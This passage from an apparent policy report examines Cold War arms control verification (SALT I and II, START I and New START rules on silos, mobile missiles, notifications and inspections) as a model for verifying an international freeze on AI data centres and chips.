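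The United States suggested that the Soviets destroy their old control centres or fit the new silos with different doors, but got little response. The United States closed the matter in early 1977 after concluding that the silos were being used as control centres. This account comes from *Compliance With SALT I Agreements*, a State Department report that the U.S. Senate printed in a 1979 hearing record.

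The same report describes a Soviet complaint about the shelters American crews used while modernising Minuteman silos, which held most of the American ICBMs. The crews had long put small shelters over the silos to keep out the weather, but in 1973 they switched to prefabricated ones of about 2,700 square feet. Between four and twelve were up at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. The Soviets called this deliberate concealment. The Americans denied it, but cut the shelters' size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979. SALT II then banned shelters over silos if they impeded satellite checks.

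Both sides took such complaints to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that met privately in Geneva at least twice a year. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, told senators that the Soviets insisted on raising roughly as many complaints as they received. The Senate Intelligence Committee still found the commission valuable for resolving ambiguities, but expected the Soviets to exploit any that SALT II left.

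How much certainty a government needs from such checks is partly a policy choice. The CIA's *SALT II* argues that verification has to catch new weapons only in numbers that would matter strategically, not every small breach. By that standard, four years of questions about the control centres were justified, because 150 missiles would have mattered, but the centres were not necessarily a reason to end the agreement.

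Data centres would make Colby's problem worse. A launch control centre had no other use, and a fake one would have been an expensive way to hide a missile. An ordinary cloud data centre earns money from its normal business, already has power and cooling, and could house some AI chips without any change visible to a satellite. A compute freeze would need a way to see inside exempt data centres, or at least a limit on the power available to them.

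### The missiles that nobody had built yet

Article I covered only "fixed" launchers, so it did not limit mobile ICBMs. The United States wanted to ban them because they would be hard to verify. According to the Aerospace Corporation's commentary, the Soviet Union answered that neither side had any, so a freeze should not apply to them, and it opposed a ban in any later treaty. On 20 May 1972, six days before the signing, the American delegation withdrew its proposal and declared instead that the United States would regard the deployment of mobile ICBMs as "inconsistent with the objectives" of the agreement.

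The declaration did not bind the Soviet Union. The State Department's 1979 report found no sign that the Soviets had deployed a mobile ICBM, but they were deploying the SS-20, a shorter-range mobile missile. Critics worried that a lighter payload or another rocket stage would give it intercontinental range. The SS-20 also appeared to share components with the SS-16, a Soviet ICBM, and the two would have been very difficult to tell apart once both were in service.

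SALT II would have filled the gap for a short time. In its Protocol, reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, each side promised not to deploy mobile ICBM launchers or test-fly ICBMs from them until the end of 1981. After that, mobile launchers would be legal but would count towards the treaty's totals, unless the two sides agreed otherwise. The Soviets also agreed not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16 while the treaty lasted. Neither the treaty nor the Protocol entered into force. According to the Aerospace Corporation's commentary on SALT II, President Carter asked the Senate to put off its debate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, although both governments later said they would observe the terms.

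A negotiator could easily reuse the Soviet argument for leaving out mobile missiles in 1972, saying that hardly anyone runs frontier models in truck-sized containers, so a freeze on data centres need not cover them. But such containers would be easier to ban before a company had invested in them.

### More warheads in the same silos

Article I limited launchers, and Article IV let each side put better missiles in them. The Minuteman III could carry three warheads and aim each at a different target. Kissinger's office expected the new missile to raise the Minuteman force from about 1,100 warheads to about 2,100 without any new silos. In its notes, the office told briefers to present this as an advantage, because the agreement stopped Soviet programmes but not the American one.

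The negotiators had discussed limits on multiple warheads without success. The United States offered to ban testing and deployment, which it could observe. The Soviet Union preferred to limit production and deployment but would not accept the inspections needed to check production.

Soviet missiles then caught up. From 1974 the Soviet Union deployed four new ICBMs, three of them with multiple warheads, according to the Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979). By the time of SALT II, the Soviets had tested the SS-17 with four warheads, the SS-19 with six and the SS-18 with ten. SALT II would have limited each type of missile to the largest number of warheads already tested on it, and would have allowed each side 820 launchers for ICBMs with multiple warheads. If the Soviet Union had put SS-18s in its 308 launchers for heavy missiles and SS-19s in the other 512, it would have had 6,152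 warheads in about half the launchers it had in 1972.

The limit on silo size did little to prevent this, partly because of its wording. A silo is roughly a cylinder, with a volume proportional to its depth and to the square of its diameter. A 15% increase in "dimensions" could therefore mean any of these:

| Change | Increase in volume |
|---|---|
| 15% deeper | 15% |
| 15% wider | 32% |
| 15% deeper and wider | 52% |

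Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, said that the limit allowed a silo to become 15% wider or 15% deeper, or to grow by a smaller amount in both dimensions, but not by 15% in both. Kissinger told the National Security Council that the two sides had never fully defined the limit. SALT II settled the matter by limiting the increase in volume to 32%, the increase that results from making a silo 15% wider and no deeper.

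The Soviets hardly needed the extra room. The Heritage Foundation's 1978 report gives the volume of the SS-11, the light missile in many Soviet silos, as 69 cubic metres, and that of its replacement, the SS-19, as about 100. The foundation's 1979 report puts the increase at more than 60%. Kissinger explained that the SS-19 used the existing space better, and he judged it legal.

The United States had tried to prevent this with another declaration. After the Soviets refused to agree on a definition of a heavy missile, the American delegation announced on the day of the signing that it would treat any missile significantly larger than the SS-11 as heavy. The defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told the 1975 meeting that the Soviets had violated the American statement but not the agreement. He added that such statements "make you feel good, but not much else". Kissinger noted that the MX could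 use spare room in American silos in the same way, and the United States began deploying it in existing silos in 1986.

### When a data centre counts as new

Unlike SALT I, START I defined when construction starts, because its drafters needed to know when a new silo entered the count. Under Article III(7), a silo counted once its excavation and concrete were complete, or 12 months after digging began, whichever came first. From then on, the treaty treated it as containing a missile, even if it was empty. The 12-month limit stopped an owner from keeping a silo out of the count by leaving it unfinished.

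A compute freeze could use the same rule to decide which unfinished sites owners may complete. If the freeze began on 1 July 2027, a company that started digging in May 2026 could finish, because it started more than 12 months earlier. A company that started in March 2027 could also finish if it had completed its excavation and foundations by June. A company that broke ground on 10 June after hearing that a freeze was coming, and had only a trench by July, would have to stop. SALT I's looser test of "active construction" might have let it continue.

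The rule would need changes for data centres, however. A company could dig a token trench at each of thirty possible sites and wait 12 months, so the drafters should also require continuous work, much as the State Department read SALT I to exclude suspended construction. Foundations are also a poor sign of a building's purpose, because a data centre's could belong to a warehouse, while concrete poured deep into a narrow shaft on a missile field is probably for a missile. A better sign would be enough completed electrical and cooling equipment to run AI chips above an agreed power level.

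Some data centres involve little or no digging. In 2024 xAI put its first Colossus cluster in a disused factory in Memphis and had it running in about four months, so a rule based on excavation might never have applied. SALT II has a more useful rule for conversions, under which a silo being converted for missiles with multiple warheads counted as converted once the work reached the stage that "first definitely indicates" its purpose. For a factory, that stage could be the arrival of transformers and chillers far beyond what ordinary manufacturing needs.

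The drafters would also have to define a site. Under Epoch AI's 10 km rule of thumb, the owner of a frozen site could keep adding buildings nearby and still have one site. The freeze therefore needs a limit on each site's size, as SALT I had for silos. The choice of unit matters, as it did then. A 15% limit on growth in floor area would do little, because newer chips fit far more computing into the same space.

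### Replacing the chips

A worked example shows how much a frozen site could grow. On the day of the freeze, the site contains 100,000 H100 chips. Each draws about 1.4 kW, including its share of the servers and networking, so the site uses about 140 MW. The owner then buys chips worth 2.3 H100-equivalents each, like Google's TPUv7, which draw 1.9 kW each on the same basis. Both power figures are assumptions, but the second implies about 1,210 H100-equivalents per megawatt, which is in line with four of the five largest sites in late 2026.

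| Rule for the site | Chips | Power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before replacement | 100,000 | 140 | 100,000 |
| Power may not rise | 73,700 | 140 | 169,000 |
| Power may rise by 15% | 84,700 | 161 | 195,000 |
| Number of chips may not rise | 100,000 | 190 | 230,000 |

The number of sites stays at one in every case. A limit on the number of chips is the weakest of the three rules, for the same reason that a limit on missiles did not limit warheads. Even a strict limit on power lets the site's computing capacity grow by about 70% when its chips are replaced once. If computing per watt then improved by 40% a year, capacity would grow by another factor of 5.4 over the next five years, the length of time SALT I lasted.

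A freeze on power would still slow growth a great deal. Without one, if the capacity of the largest site doubled once a year, which is slower than its recent pace, it would grow 32-fold in five years. To prevent growth altogether, the limit would have to be in H100-equivalents, and someone would have to check which chips were inside each site.

Whether growth inside frozen sites is a problem depends on the purpose of the limit. A government that wants a rival's compute to stay exposed, or easy to monitor, may prefer that the rival add capacity at known sites. But the freeze would fail a government that wants to limit the rival's total compute, much as SALT I failed to limit the number of warheads.

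The old chips threaten a dispersal limit more directly. Once the new ones are running at the declared site, the owner in the example has 100,000 working H100s to spare, which could fill five undeclared buildings of 28 MW each. SALT II addressed a related problem by forbidding each side to store more ICBMs at launch sites than normal deployment required, or to develop systems for reloading silos rapidly. A congressional panel had warned that some new Soviet silos could fire again within hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments*.

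A compute freeze could borrow SALT I's standard for retired launchers. Each country had to dismantle an old launcher so thoroughly that reactivating it would take substantially longer than building a new one. The Soviets cared enough about this to ask in 1975 about 177 American launchers that had been out of service since 1966. A chip stored in a warehouse would not meet this standard, because a technician can put it back in a server in minutes. The chip's owner would have to destroy replaced chips or keep them at a declared site where they still counted towards its limit.

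## Confining what can move: START I's rules for mobile missiles

SALT I had left mobile ICBMs unlimited, and by the time the two sides signed START I in 1991, the Soviet Union had more than 300 of them on roads and railways. The negotiators gave each road-mobile launcher a small home area inside a much larger region, listed the reasons it could leave, and set different limits and notice requirements for each. The rules restricted where a launcher was based far more tightly than where it could drive.

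### How a proposed ban became a set of boundaries

In November 1985 the Reagan administration again proposed a complete ban on mobile ICBMs, which were still hard to count. The Soviet Union had little reason to agree, because it had just begun to field the SS-25, a road-mobile missile with one warhead. In 1987 it also put the ten-warhead SS-24 on trains.

The American position was also awkward because the Reagan administration was asking Congress to pay for mobile missiles while asking the Soviet Union to scrap its own. Dombey (1986), in *Forgoing SALT*, a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) working paper, assumed a force of 500 small missiles on four bases in the Southwest. They would roam at random in peacetime and spread out further on warning of an attack. At the end of 1986 Reagan also approved a plan to put MX missiles on trains.

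Meanwhile, counting mobile missiles had become easier. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American monitors began watching the gates of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk. The American legal analysis *START I* describes much of the gate equipment planned for the new treaty as equivalent to what was already in use there. If monitors could count missiles as they left the factory, they didn't have to follow each one around the country. In September 1989 Secretary of State James Baker told the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, that the United States would drop its proposed ban on mobile missiles if Congress funded the American ones.

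The two sides then agreed to cap the number of warheads on mobile ICBMs. The treaty text from the US Department of State allows each side 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles, with at most 1,100 of them on mobile ICBMs. A side could reach that limit with 1,100 single-warhead SS-25s or 110 ten-warhead SS-24s. The Soviet Union declared that it had 288 SS-25s and 33 SS-24s on trains as of September 1990. Together these carried 618 warheads, so it had room to build more. The treaty also lists the MX as an American mobile missile, but the United States never deployed it on trains.

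### A small area inside a large one

Article VI required each side to base its road-mobile launchers in restricted areas. Each area could cover at most five square kilometres and hold at most ten launchers, all for the same type of missile. It could contain only enough garages for the launchers declared there, so neither side could legally keep a spare garage for an extra launcher.

Each restricted area had to lie inside a deployment area of at most 125,000 square km. That is about the size of a square 350 km on a side, and 25,000 times the size of the largest restricted area allowed. A deployment area could contain only one missile base, but that base could have several restricted areas and one maintenance facility. The State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions* describes a deployment area as the region where road-mobile launchers carry out routine movements and exercises.

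A launcher could be "based" in a restricted area and spend weeks somewhere else. The treaty does not define "based", but the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* explains, in discussing air bases, that the term refers to a permanent facility for long-term operations, not temporary stationing. A rule on where AI chips are "based" would need the same distinction, since an owner could otherwise describe a long stay at an undeclared site as temporary.

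Article VI capped the size of each restricted area, but a side could create as many as it wanted, provided it declared them and stayed within the treaty's limits on launchers and warheads. Because each area could hold at most ten launchers, a side with 1,100 single-warhead mobile missiles would have needed at least 110 areas. The article therefore stopped a side from crowding its launchers together, which is almost the reverse of limiting dispersal.

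Rail-mobile missiles had different rules because trains need tracks. Each side could have at most seven rail garrisons, with up to five parking sites each and one train per site. A garrison could have no more than two entrances, and all track inside it had to be within 20 km of an entrance, measured along the rails. Soviet trains carried three missiles each, so 35 trains would have carried 105 missiles with 1,050 warheads, just under the mobile ceiling. The limit of seven may also reflect American plans, since the Air Force had chosen seven bases for its MX trains.

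Article IV limited each side to 250 spare missiles for mobile launchers, because a side could use spares to reload launchers or fill undeclared ones. It limited mobile launchers without missiles to 110 per side. A base's maintenance facility could hold no more than two spare missiles of each type. Factories, repair shops and warehouses for a type of road-mobile missile had to be at least 100 km from any deployment area for that type. The treaty also banned rapid reloading.

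A similar distance rule would do less to keep replaced AI chips out of undeclared sites, because many ordinary buildings could house them.

### Four reasons to leave

A road-mobile launcher could leave its restricted area for a routine movement, a relocation, an exercise dispersal or an operational dispersal. It could leave its deployment area only for a relocation or an operational dispersal.

| Reason for leaving | Where a road-mobile launcher could go | How many at once | Time limit |
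|---|---|---|---|
| Routine movement | Within its deployment area | No limit | None |
| Relocation | To another location, including one outside its deployment area | 15% of deployed road-mobile launchers or five, whichever is greater | 25 days |
| Exercise dispersal | Within its deployment area | No limit | 30 days, at most twice in any two calendar years |
| Operational dispersal | Beyond its deployment area | No limit | None |

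Routine movements covered ordinary patrols and training. Article VI did not limit how many road-mobile launchers could be on routine movements at once, so all of them could legally have been out in their deployment areas on the same day. Trains had no deployment areas and could use the wider railway network, but no more than half the rail-mobile launchers could be on routine movements at once. For relocations, the rail limit was 20% or five launchers, whichever was greater.

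Unlike a relocation, which was one-way, an exercise dispersal had to end with the launchers back in their restricted areas or accounted for individually. The other side could not carry out routine inspections of the participating bases during an exercise, so a side that wanted to cheat had a reason to hold exercises often and at convenient times. Article XIII therefore limited their frequency and banned them during the first round of inspections. A side also could not start one from a base that inspectors had already chosen to visit. But the article required no gap between exercises, so a side could have held two in a row and kept inspectors away for almost 60 days.

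Article XIII also covered launchers that were already out when an exercise began. Those on a routine movement joined the exercise, but those being relocated stayed under the relocation rules, so a side could not use an exercise to extend a relocation past its 25-day limit.

### The Soviet force of 1990

The Soviet Union declared 288 road-mobile launchers in 1990. At ten launchers per restricted area, it needed at least 29 areas. Soviet regiments normally had nine launchers each, so 32 is a more realistic figure.

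Up to 15% of the 288 launchers, or 43, could be outside their restricted areas at once for relocation. The alternative allowance of five would have mattered only to a force of 33 launchers or fewer. The Soviet Union's 33 rail-mobile launchers made up 11 trains, which needed at least three garrisons. Up to 16 of these launchers could be on routine movements and six could be relocating. If the trains stayed intact, five could be on routine movements and two could be relocating.

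The 15% rule limited how fast launchers could be relocated, but not how many in total. By moving 43 launchers every 25 days, the Soviet Union could have sent all 288 to different bases in seven batches, within 175 days. It would have had to declare any new bases, but Article VI would not have prevented the moves.

Of the four movements, relocation is the closest to what owners do with AI chips, which usually go to a new building and stay there. A similar quota for compute would let owners replace equipment and move out of failing sites, but would make a sudden mass transfer illegal. At 15% every 25 days, however, a state could still disperse all its compute in under six months, less time than a large data centre usually takes to build.

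### Which movements the other side heard about

START I did not require notice when a road-mobile launcher left its restricted area for a routine movement inside its deployment area. The State Department's *START Treaty Notification Protocol* contains no such requirement. The full list of message types in the *Protocol on Notifications* includes a train's departure for routine movement and its return, but nothing equivalent for road-mobile launchers.

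| Movement | Notice at the start | Notice at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Road-mobile, routine | None | None |
| Rail-mobile, routine | At least 24 hours before departure: garrison, number of launchers, date | Within 24 hours of return: garrison, number of launchers, date |
| Relocation, road or rail | At least 24 hours before departure: origin, destination, number of launchers, date | Within 48 hours of arrival: dates, places and missile serial numbers, plus past positions for road-mobile launchers |
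| Exercise dispersal | Within 18 hours after it began: bases involved, date and time | Within eight hours after it ended: date and time, and how many launchers had not returned |

The rules for road and rail differ because of the quotas. The *START I* analysis explains that the notices for trains helped the other side check that no more than half the rail-mobile launchers were on routine movements. Road-mobile launchers had no such quota, so notices would not have served that purpose, and the other side could have used them to learn when a garrison was empty and when it was worth attacking.

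The rule for exercises also protected the launchers. Notice could come up to 18 hours after an exercise began, so crews could leave before the other side knew. If a launcher was still away when the exercise ended, its owner had to explain why and give its location, unless the owner arranged transport there for inspectors.

START I required the most detail about relocations. Suppose a crew drives an SS-25 to a base 1,500 km away and spends 12 days outside any deployment area. At least a day before departure, the Soviet Union reports the origin, the destination and the date, but not the route. Within two days of arrival, it reports the missile's serial number and the launcher's positions during those 12 days, with at least one position for every four days. The United States can compare those positions with its satellite photographs from the same dates.

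Because the second notice came only after the trip was over, the United States could use the launcher's positions to help with the count but not to attack it. A state that feared theft or sabotage on the road could report the movement of AI chips in the same way, withholding the route until the shipment arrived, though this would protect the chips only in transit.

Each side sent these notices through a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, a permanent communications office that had to acknowledge each message within an hour. An annex to the *Protocol on Notifications* barred both sides from publishing geographic coordinates from a notice. Both sides also had to keep details of relocations and dispersals secret for three months after the activity ended, and longer if the side that supplied them asked. Companies that want to keep their data centre plans from competitors might accept a similar arrangement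 more readily than a public register.

### Suspending the rules in an emergency

A rule that kept mobile missiles near their bases during a crisis would have defeated the purpose of making them mobile. Article XIV therefore let either side declare an operational dispersal whenever it chose, and did not define an emergency or require proof of one. The dispersal could include submarines and bombers as well as mobile launchers. Once a dispersal began, the treaty treated all of that side's strategic weapons as part of it, including any that had not moved.

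During the dispersal, the side could suspend:

- its notices to the other side, apart from the advance notices of missile launches that a separate 1988 agreement required;
- the other side's right to inspect;
- the other side's right to ask for launchers to be displayed in the open;
- its own work on destroying or converting weapons.

Article XIV did not suspend the limits on launchers and warheads during a dispersal, so a side that built extra missiles would still have violated the treaty. Its list of suspended obligations also omits the permanent monitoring of missile factories, which the treaty elsewhere treats as separate from inspections. Read literally, the article required a side to let the factory monitors stay even while it closed its bases to inspectors.

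Suppose a side reported that its dispersal ended at noon on 1 June and sent the notice at once. It had to resume its other notices by 4 June, and from 5 June the other side could again inspect and request displays. By the end of the dispersal, road-mobile launchers had to be back in their deployment areas or relocating, but they did not have to be in their restricted areas. An inspector who arrived on 5 June might therefore still have found some garages empty.

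The treaty included some ways to restore the count after a dispersal. For 30 days afterward, the other side could make up to two requests for displays at mobile-missile or air bases without using up its annual allowance. The side that had dispersed also had to send complete updated data and certain notices it had withheld. The other side could then compare the new totals with the old ones, though none of this would have shown where each launcher had been.

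The risk of alarming the other side was probably a better safeguard against abuse of Article XIV than anything in the article itself. A side could have declared a dispersal to avoid an inconvenient inspection, but it would have had to announce that all its nuclear forces were dispersing, and the other side might have put its own on alert. An equivalent clause for compute would have less of this protection. A government could say that it was moving chips because of a cyberattack or a failing power grid, and its rival would have little reason to prepare for war. The chips might also stay in their new location after the emergency, since nothing about a data centre would require moving them back.

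### Covering a deployment area with warheads

An attacker that does not know where a launcher is can fire a barrage, with enough warheads to cover the whole area where the launcher might be. Dombey's analysis for the CBO can be used to estimate how many warheads it would take to barrage a START I deployment area, although she wrote it five years before the treaty and about a Soviet attack on American missiles.

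In her worst case, the Soviet Union has greatly expanded its forces by 1996 and fires about 8,500 warheads at the small American missiles as they scatter. The barrage covers 19,159 square miles, or about 49,600 square km, and destroys 87% of the 500 missiles. Each warhead therefore covers

$$\frac{49{,}600\ \text{km}^2}{8{,}500} \approx 5.8\ \text{km}^2$$

At the same density, a barrage of a deployment area of the maximum size would take

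$$\frac{125{,}000\ \text{km}^2}{5.8\ \text{km}^2} \approx 21{,}400\ \text{warheads}$$

using the unrounded figure for coverage. START I allowed each side 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles. If the United States had fired all of them at one deployment area, it would have covered about 23% of it. The Soviet Union had several such areas.

The estimate is rough and probably too high for Soviet launchers. Dombey assumed the American launchers could withstand a blast of 30 pounds per square inch, while the Soviet ones were large trucks without comparable armour. If a warhead could disable them at twice the distance, it would cover four times the area, and the barrage would take about 5,400 warheads. At three times the distance, it would take about 2,400. Launchers also need roads and firm ground, so an attacker could skip lakes, swamps and steep hills. But many American warheads were less powerful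 than the Soviet ones in her calculation, which would raise the number.

Even if an attacker needed only 2,400 warheads to destroy the launchers at one base, it would use far more warheads than it destroyed. If the base had four regiments, it would have 36 launchers with one warhead each. In Dombey's own example, the Soviet Union uses 40% of all its warheads to destroy 435 American ones, about 3% of the American total.

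An attacker needs far fewer warheads if the launchers are inside their restricted areas. One of Dombey's warheads covers slightly more than five square km, the largest restricted area the treaty allows. Destroying the launchers in the minimum of 29 restricted areas could therefore take as few as 29 well-aimed warheads, or 58 if the attacker sent two to each area in case one failed. The number rises quickly if the crews leave in time. After 20 minutes at 30 km per hour, a launcher could be anywhere within 10 km of its starting point, an area of about 314 square km.

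| Where the launchers are | Area to cover (square km) | Warheads at CBO density |
|---|---|---|
| Inside one restricted area | 5 | 1 |
| Within 10 km of it | 314 | 54 |
| Anywhere in a full-sized deployment area | 125,000 | 21,400 |

START I thus let the owner largely decide how exposed its missiles were. A launcher in its garage was an easier target than a missile in a hardened silo, but on patrol it was safe from any attacker that couldn't track it. Dombey thought that finding individual launchers and redirecting missiles towards them in flight would be extremely difficult and costly. Her judgement dates from 1986 and may be less reliable now that satellites pass over more often and more of them carry radar.

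Her cost estimates also show why the size of the deployment area mattered. She compared three ways for the United States to keep 250 warheads safe from the expanded Soviet force. Buying more single-warhead missiles would have added $73 billion to the programme's cost, in 1987 dollars, and buying more two-warhead missiles would have added $30 billion. Spreading the original 500 missiles over about twice as much land would have added only $2 billion. A strict limit on area would have ruled out this cheapest option. START I's limit was not strict, since Dombey's figures imply that all 500 missiles would have scattered over about 57,000 square km on warning, less than half of one deployment area under the treaty.

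Copying these distances would do little to keep AI data centres exposed, because a declared data centre stays in the top row of the table whatever the boundary. A boundary could help with counting by reducing the area analysts must search for undeclared sites, but with this one they would still have to search an area the size of a small country.

### What New START kept and dropped

New START replaced START I's detailed rules for mobile missiles with much simpler ones. Each side still had to keep its deployed ICBM launchers at declared bases, give its missiles serial numbers, and exchange data on where its forces were. Each side could still use camouflage and shelters at its bases.

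New START dropped START I's separate ceiling on warheads on mobile missiles, its 125,000 square km deployment areas, its quota for relocations, and its rules on exercise and operational dispersals. By 2010 Russia was the only party with mobile ICBMs, so it alone would have had to follow such rules. The negotiators relied instead on overall limits for each side: 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers, and 1,550 warheads.

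The simpler wording caused an argument over missile trains. Ford (2010), in *Does "New START" Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?*, pointed out that the treaty's protocol defined a mobile launcher as a launching mechanism on a "self-propelled device". A railway wagon needs a locomotive to pull it, so on that reading Russia could have built any number of missile trains without counting them under the treaty. Ford, a former American arms control official, was unsure of this reading and invited the Obama administration to correct it. He also objected that the treaty set no limit on spare missiles, which a crew could use to reload a mobile launcher within hours.

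Russia had already retired its missile trains, so rail-mobile missiles were a hypothetical question, as mobile missiles had been in 1972. This time the US Senate dealt with the question before anyone built new ones, by attaching an understanding to its approval of New START in December 2010 that any new rail-mobile missiles and their launchers would count towards the treaty's limits.

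## Checking the number of mobile missiles under START I

Mobile missiles on patrol were hard to find, so neither side could count the other's by locating them all at once. START I relied instead on overlapping checks at factories and bases and from satellites. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes a verifiable treaty as an "interlocking web" of rules that deter cheating, make it more expensive or reveal it sooner.

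### One missile from factory to scrapyard

The Soviet Union, and later Russia, assembled the SS-25 at Votkinsk, about 1,000 km east of Moscow. Workers there sealed each missile in a launch canister, the tube a crew would later fire it from. The American government's *START I -- Article by Article Legal Analysis* describes how the two sides set up such a plant for portal monitoring, the permanent inspection of a factory's exits. The plant had a fence and one main gate, or portal, with no more than one railway line through it. It could also have two other road exits and four doors for staff, too narrow for a missile. American monitors could not go inside, but they could patrol the fence and watch every exit.

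Anything large enough to hold a missile had to leave through the portal. An escort from the host country told the monitors what was leaving at least 30 minutes in advance. The monitors measured each missile's canister and read its serial number, and they could check that other large containers and vehicles did not hide a missile. The size threshold was 10% below the canister's length and diameter, so that the plant could not slip a missile out without its canister. Monitoring continued even during an operational dispersal, because a break would have weakened confidence in the count of spare missiles.

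The serial number, which the treaty calls a unique identifier, was the factory's own production number, and no two missiles could share one. The owner had to report each new missile's serial number within five days of production. Missiles that left the plant after the treaty was signed carried the number on both the canister and the first stage, while older ones carried it only on the canister. Soviet negotiators said they were not certain of the first-stage numbers on the older missiles, and that opening the canisters to read them would be an unacceptable burden.

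Outside the plant, a missile was either on a deployed launcher or among the 250 permitted spares, of which no more than 125 could be for trains. The treaty text from the US Department of State lists where an owner could keep spares, such as storage and repair facilities, test ranges and maintenance facilities at missile bases. A spare could spend at most 30 days in transit, so its owner could not keep it on the road indefinitely. Similar rules covered the 110 permitted launchers without missiles. A canister counted as full from the day it left the plant until the owner fired the missile or removed the missile to destroy it, so an owner could not lower its missile count by claiming that some canisters were empty.

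At its base, the missile joined the count of deployed missiles, and inspectors could read its number when they visited.

Most missiles were removed from the count when the country that owned them fired them in tests or destroyed them. The country had to give 30 days' notice before destroying a missile. Inspectors measured the missile and read its number, then watched crews burn or blow up the rocket stages and cut up or crush the canister. The country could keep the warhead. To destroy a launcher, crews had to wreck the mechanism that raised the missile and cut at least 78 cm off the chassis. The treaty banned reattaching the piece because Soviet crews had welded sections back onto some vehicles they had cut up under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

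### Declarations and inspections

Each side declared how many missiles and launchers of each type it had at each facility, so that inspectors could compare their findings with the declared numbers. The first figures described the forces of September 1990. Each side updated them within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force and every six months after that, and reported individual changes in between. Each side also exhibited an example of each type of missile for the other to measure. Later measurements had to come within 3% of the declared dimensions.

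For most inspections, a team of up to ten flew to one of two or three agreed airports and named the site only after landing. The host usually had nine hours to take the team there. Within an hour of the deadline for naming the site, the host had to stop anything large enough to hold a missile from leaving.

Road-mobile bases needed a different timetable because many launchers might be out on patrol. For a routine inspection, the owner had 24 hours to bring all the base's launchers back to their restricted areas, except those under maintenance, relocating or unable to return for reasons beyond the owner's control. The inspectors chose which restricted area to visit only after they arrived. The recall also made satellite photographs more useful. If the owner said all the base's launchers were back, and a satellite photographed another one in the woods that day, the owner would have had to explain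 it.

Five kinds of inspection mattered most for counting mobile missiles:

| Inspection | What inspectors checked | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline data | The opening declaration; they could visit every restricted area | One 120-day period at the start |
| Data update | Later declarations, at one restricted area and the maintenance facility of a chosen base | 15 a year, including suspect-site inspections |
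| Suspect-site | Whether a listed plant was secretly assembling mobile missiles | Part of the same 15 |
| Post-exercise dispersal | Whether launchers had returned from an exercise, across a whole base | Up to 40% of the bases involved, and at least one |
| Formerly declared facility | Whether a closed site was still out of use | Three a year |

The baseline inspections began on 1 March 1995, according to a briefing by Brigadier General Gregory Govan of the On-Site Inspection Agency, which carried out the American inspections. Inspections after an exercise had a larger scope, which made up for the weeks when inspectors could not visit the bases involved.

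Despite their name, suspect-site inspections were limited to plants on an agreed list. If the United States saw something odd elsewhere, it could raise the matter in the treaty's joint commission. The commission might agree to a special visit, but the site's owner could refuse.

### Displays in the open

Up to seven times a year, each side could also ask the other to move weapons into the open, where the requesting side's satellites could see them. Each request could cover only one type of weapon (road-mobile launchers, missile trains or heavy bombers), so every request to see bombers left one fewer for missiles.

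The owner opened the garage roofs at the restricted areas the requesting side had named, and parked the launchers beside the garages or halfway out of them. This display had to begin within 12 hours of the request and last until 18 hours after it. The requesting side could therefore count on at least six hours of display, and could time its request so that a satellite would pass over in those hours.

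One request could cover restricted areas at a single base with at most 10% of the owner's deployed road-mobile launchers. For the 288 launchers the Soviet Union had in 1990, the limit would have been 28, enough to cover three areas with nine launchers each. If the United States had used all seven requests this way, it could have requested displays at areas that were home to 189 launchers, about two-thirds of the total. But the owner had to display only the launchers in those areas at the time and did not have to recall any from patrol. A display could therefore expose an extra launcher in a garage but could not confirm the size of the whole force.

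### Why samples could not find a hidden launcher

Suppose a country declares 288 road-mobile launchers, nine in each of 32 restricted areas, but keeps 20 more, loaded with missiles, in undeclared sheds. Inspectors would find nine launchers in each restricted area they visited, whether they visited five or all 32. They would have no chance of finding the other 20, because they can choose only from sites the country has declared.

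Sampling works much better against cheating at declared sites. If three of the 32 areas contain an extra launcher, and inspectors visit *n* areas at random, the chance that they find at least one of the three is

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{29}{n}}{\binom{32}{n}}$$

| Areas visited | Chance of detection if three declared areas have an extra launcher | Chance if all the extra launchers are at undeclared sites |
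|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 0 |
| 10 | 69% | 0 |
| 15 | 86% | 0 |
| 32 | 100% | 0 |

Fifteen visits would have used up the annual quota for data updates, which also had to cover silos, submarine bases, air bases and suspect plants.

A hidden launcher is useless without a missile, however, and the monitors at the factory were counting missiles. Their count could be used in a simple sum:

$$\text{stock now} = \text{starting stock} + \text{missiles leaving the factory} - \text{missiles fired or destroyed}$$

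Suppose the country starts with 350 missiles. Over five years, monitors count 60 leaving the factory. It fires ten in tests, which the other side can track, and destroys 30 in front of inspectors, so it should now have 370. If 20 of these are on hidden launchers, it has only 350 left to show. If it declares 350, the other side will see that the total is 20 short. If it declares 370, some declared sites must have fewer missiles than they should, and sampling can find a shortage as easily as a surplus. If three of the 32 areas have shortages, the middle column of the table gives the chances of detection.

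The owner could try to cover the shortages by driving missiles from one base to another ahead of the inspectors. Serial numbers make that risky, because inspectors might read the same number at two bases. A single missile can also be enough to prove a violation, if inspectors find one whose number is not in the declared data.

This accounting cannot detect missiles that the owner hid before the counting began. If the country started with 370 missiles but declared 350, the records would still balance every year, and the count would stay 20 too low for as long as the treaty lasted. The count would also miss missiles made in a secret factory.

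As with SALT II, the United States wanted checks that would catch militarily significant violations, and according to the Congressional Research Service, it needed to catch them in time to respond. Twenty hidden single-warhead missiles would have added about 0.4% to the 4,900 warheads that START I allowed on ballistic missiles. To gain a real advantage, a side would have needed to hide hundreds of missiles, and everyone who built, guarded and maintained them would have had to keep the secret.

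### The record from 1995 to 2009

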